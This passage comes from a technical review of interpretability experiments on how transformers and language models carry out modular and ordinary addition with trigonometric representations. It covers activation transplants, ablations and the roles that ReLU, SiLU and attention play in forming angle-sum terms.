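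| What the transplanted part holds | From 0 + 3 | From 3 + 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The product cos(wa)cos(wb) | 2 | 2 |
| The absolute value of cos(wa) + cos(wb) | 1 | 4 |
| Both angle-sum terms | 3 | 6 |

In the first row, the cosine of the angle sum becomes 0 + 0.433 and the sine stays at 0.5, so the arrow points at 49 degrees, closest to 2 o'clock. In the second row, the cosine is half the difference between the two absolute values, which is ½(1 − 0.366) = 0.317 for the first source and ½(0 − 0.366) = −0.183 for the second. The sine stays at 0.259, so the arrows point at 39 and 125 degrees, closest to 1 and 4 o'clock.

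For Nanda's transformer, 2 + 0 and 2 + 2 would work as sources at k = 14. The products of their cosines are nearly equal, at 0.014 and 0.000, but the absolute values of their cosine sums are 1.014 and 0.028. Nearly all the products at this frequency should come from ReLU. The researcher would first have to measure the neurons' input phases to choose which neurons to transplant. The other four frequencies would usually keep the answer from changing, so the researcher would check the wave at k = 14 in the scores.

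Swapping part of each neuron's input could show how much of the multiplying attention and ReLU each do. The researcher would replace the waves that depend only on a with those of another number a′, leave any waves in a+b unchanged, and then apply ReLU. The answer should change to a′+b if ReLU does all the multiplying, and remain a+b if attention has already done it. A result in between would give a rough measure of their shares.

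Such a test can favor the proposed algorithm over one rival even when the network follows another that nobody has considered. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) points out that no systematic method exists for choosing which candidate algorithms to test.

### What published interventions have covered

Searches found no interchange test of the product terms or the angle-sum terms in a modular-addition network. The closest published experiments address other questions.

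*Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) describes an experiment on a 48-layer transformer that performs arithmetic modulo 97. To find the attention heads that matter, the researchers swapped activations between inputs and measured how much each swap raised the score of the correct answer. This locates part of the computation but does not identify the quantities that the heads pass on.

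Riemenschneider and Frank also removed eight directions just before the MLP layer, which lowered accuracy by 93 percentage points in networks trained only on addition. This drop does not show which part of the network multiplies, because the removed directions may have carried the single waves in a and b that ReLU needs, as well as any waves in a+b that attention had already formed. The researchers chose the directions in which the average activation varied most with the answer. For a fixed answer, single waves average to zero over all pairs, but the researchers estimated the directions from only the 30% of pairs used for training, or about 34 pairs per answer. With so few pairs, the single waves do not fully cancel.

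He and colleagues came closer to testing the neurons by replacing ReLU with other functions in a trained network without attention. Their experiment shows which property of the activation function the network needs, but it does not test whether any part of the network holds a separate product.

*Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) shows why transplants are worth the effort, using a different arithmetic task. The researchers trained transformers to convert a number N to base B and report the digit at position D. For example, if N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the answer is 15. The obvious method divides N by B^D. A simple linear formula applied to the activations at D's position in the input explained 96% of the variance in this quotient, so it seemed likely that the network calculated the quotient there and sent it to the output.

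They tested this by replacing what the output positions read from that place with the corresponding values from another input, the source. If the path had carried the quotient, changing N or B in the source should have changed the answer, but neither did in any case tested. When only D differed, the network switched to the source's answer 99.8% of the time. The path carried the digit position and not the quotient, even though the quotient was easy to find in the activations.

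This shows that finding cos(wa)cos(wb) in a neuron's activation is not enough to conclude that the network uses it as a separate step. Modular-addition networks may still use these products, and the replacement experiments established that the waves in a+b matter for the answer.

### The same gap in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark had the same difficulty with ordinary addition in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They found that these models represent a number by waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, together with a component that grows steadily with the number, and they called this shape a helix.

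"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" describes one test of the helix in which GPT-J ran on a problem with a different first number, and the fitted helix for the original number was then inserted. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for inserting the actual activations. The paper also reports that MLP layers 14 to 18 mainly read the helices for a and b, and that their outputs increasingly resemble the helix for a+b. From layer 19 onwards, the MLP layers mainly read the a+b helix and turn it into an answer.

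The multiplication would have to take place between the inputs and outputs of the earlier layers. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses the angle-addition identities, but write that "we are unable to isolate this computation in the model". They say that Nanda and colleagues had the same problem, and attribute the difficulty to the many ways a model can implement the details of an algorithm.

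They also fitted waves in a, b and a+b to the individual inputs of 4,587 neurons, and the fitted inputs gave about 75% of the performance of the real ones. The activation function still had to process the fitted values, but because the fits could already include waves in a+b, the test does not establish that the neurons created those waves.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* narrows the place where the inputs combine to layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. For questions such as which month is six months after August, swapping the starting month just before that layer's MLP changed the answer as predicted more than 95% of the time. Just after the MLP, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, while swapping the resulting month began to work. The boundary is less sharp for plain addition, where swapping one of the numbers before the MLP worked only about 60% of the time.

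Neurons in this model have a way of multiplying that ReLU neurons lack. Each one computes two weighted sums, applies a smooth relative of ReLU called SiLU to one of them, and multiplies the result by the other. If the first sum is cos u and the second is cos v, the output is approximately

½ cos u cos v + ¼ cos²u cos v

In this idealised case, the product cos u cos v accounts for about 85% of the output's variance, compared with 22% for a ReLU neuron. The researchers identified 28 neurons as important for addition. On questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of these have one sum that responds to the starting point and one that responds to the number of steps. The researchers suggest that this separation lets the neurons use the built-in multiplication, but they did not test this by intervening on the two sums separately. On plain addition, both sums in all 28 neurons respond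 to both numbers, so the simple formula does not apply.

Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, tested more specifically which operation a set of neurons performs. They asked Qwen2.5-7B to move one or two steps forwards or backwards through cycles such as weekdays, months and musical notes. For each cycle, they selected a small set of neurons that largely preserved the model's performance with the rest of that layer switched off. They then switched off one cycle's neurons while the model worked on another cycle, and replaced the missing activations with values recorded on the first cycle.

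Recorded activations restored more of the lost performance when they came from a question with the same number of steps in the same direction than when they came from one with a different shift, by 0.65 on a scale where 1 means full recovery. Both sets of activations came from tasks with circular representations, so the circle alone does not determine which operation the neurons carry out. The experiment can distinguish a shift of one step from a shift of two, but it cannot show whether a network forms separate products or obtains the angle sum directly.
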